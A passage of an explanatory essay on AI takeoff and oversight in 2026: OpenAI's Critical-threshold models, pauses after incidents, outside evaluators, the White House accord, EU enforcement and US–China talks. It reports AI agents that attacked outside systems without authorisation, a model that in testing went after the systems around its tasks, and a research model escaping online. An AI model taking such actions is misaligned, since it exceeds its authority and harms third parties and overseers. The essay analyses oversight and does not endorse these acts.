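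OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, calls such a model "Critical". Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that the rules call for a halt to further development until someone has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. In practice, OpenAI measures the model, specifies the safeguards and judges whether they are good enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold and cleared the model for release, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

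OpenAI did have evidence for that decision. It built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, with problems so hard that a model might attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. Such a large change suggests that developers can learn from one model's failure before they release the next, as people who favour a gradual approach hope. But it was OpenAI's own test of a fault it already knew about, and less than three weeks later a research model got online anyway.

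By late October, OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra, a second Critical model with the protections it had built for Astra. It was available to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, and developers paid half the price of its predecessor. OpenAI had first confirmed that one of its models was Critical eight weeks earlier.

### Two readings of the pauses

People who expect a soft takeoff can find much encouragement in this record. The companies noticed problems, admitted mistakes, and stopped valuable work before anything catastrophic had happened. They also became faster at responding. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the July attack to trace it to its own agents, but paused training on about the same day as the September incident. If AI keeps producing failures that are alarming but survivable, people may learn to respond before they get worse.

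A more pessimistic reader would point out that OpenAI missed several earlier chances, paused for only two weeks and then 11 days, and decided for itself when to resume. Even if both pauses had stopped all AI progress everywhere, 25 days at the recent rate is only about one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI says that its safety work came at "great cost", but the main public estimate, from experts who spoke to Fortune, is that the compute for investigating the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That is very little for a company raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though the estimate leaves out the delays to its research, which presumably cost far more.

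A pause only needs to last as long as the repair, though, so 11 days can be enough. It matters more whether anyone without a financial interest in resuming had checked the repair, and METR and Redwood's October report suggests that outside checking had not kept up.

Both readings also tend to treat misconduct and growth in capability as the same problem. OpenAI missed what its agents were doing, but it was not obviously wrong about how capable they were. It had set out to measure their hacking ability, and it warned that Astra might be Critical more than three weeks before confirming it. The incidents show that owners can know a system is powerful and still fail for weeks to notice that it is using its power in ways they never authorised. They do not refute Hanson's argument that owners would notice an enormous increase in what their AI could do.

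None of these pauses was a response to the speed of AI research. On 17 November, 12 days after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model it has sold that meets its own "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI increased its monitoring but didn't hold the model back, and its own data may help explain why. According to Mother Jones, research OpenAI published in November used richer data than METR's report and found only a small increase in the rate of progress of OpenAI's models. The companies have so far shown that they will stop for a break-in or a badly behaved model. Nobody knows whether they would stop for a model that behaved well and was making research dramatically faster, which is also when they would have the most to lose by stopping.

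These delays matter more when there is less time to intervene. A company that lost 55 days would still have time to act in a takeoff lasting three years, but a six-week takeoff would end before the delay did.

### Who else can stop a company?

Several people inside the industry argued in 2026 that slowing down shouldn't depend on each company's judgement after each incident. Employees made the case in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Neither the letter nor the essay is binding, and the step Anthropic committed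 to on its own is the one that doesn't require it to slow down.

Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers. Evaluators already in the building could notice a problem much sooner than a team that needs 11 weeks to study the company. But they can't order Anthropic to stop a training run, and Mother Jones points out that such access exists at the company's discretion. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examination, but banks can't revoke their examiners' access.

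Independence is difficult for other reasons too. During the assessment at Anthropic, one of METR's co-authors received a job offer from the company and declined it. METR disclosed this and changed its rules so that anyone in that position would now have to withdraw from the project. It also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. This is hard to avoid when so few people understand frontier AI well enough to evaluate it.

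#### The White House accord

On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The document is one page long. As Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out, it has four layers:

- controls that monitor models during training and use;
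- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- outside auditors;
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and makes the company fix any problems.

Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement. If a company ignored its auditor, only its own board would have a duty to act.

The accord became more specific on 3 December, when the White House's AI task force met the companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" for their board committees to meet by then. Companies that keep to this timetable will have auditors about three months after signing and minimum standards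 about a month later. That's quick for a new system of oversight, but an unauthorised escape, a pause and a restart at OpenAI all happened in less than two weeks.

The US government has some power to compel AI companies to cooperate. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several of them for unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to require executives to testify and hand over documents. This could reveal what a company knew and when, but only afterwards. Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force will report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February. Its tasks include considering how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies.

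#### European powers

The European Union has gone furthest in making its rules enforceable. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

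These powers suit dangerous products better than a takeoff. The Act mainly covers models that developers place on the European market and largely exempts research and testing before then. The model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. If AI began to improve itself rapidly inside an American laboratory, withdrawing the previous model from sale in Europe wouldn't stop it, although the threat of losing European customers might give the Commission some influence.

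#### The United States and China

Domestic rules can't address the fear that another country will keep developing AI while one's own companies wait. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel to report AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, and keep human judgement in control (summarised in Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

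When Xi and Trump met on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump announced the next day that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails". This was a notable change, because he had previously rejected most regulation as a gift to China. However, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no information on what the guardrails would be or when the countries would negotiate them.

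Bessent later said that both presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The governments also haven't said how they would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They would still have to agree on which operations the agreement covers and how much human involvement is enough. The two countries continue to compete. Three days before the meeting, the United States introduced new limits on remote access to advanced chips, which China opposed.

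The incident channel is the most practical part of this, since it could stop Washington or Beijing from mistaking a runaway AI for a deliberate attack by the other. But a government can share only what it knows, so a direct line won't make up for the delay if a company takes weeks to discover that its agents attacked someone, or if a report takes 84 days to arrive.
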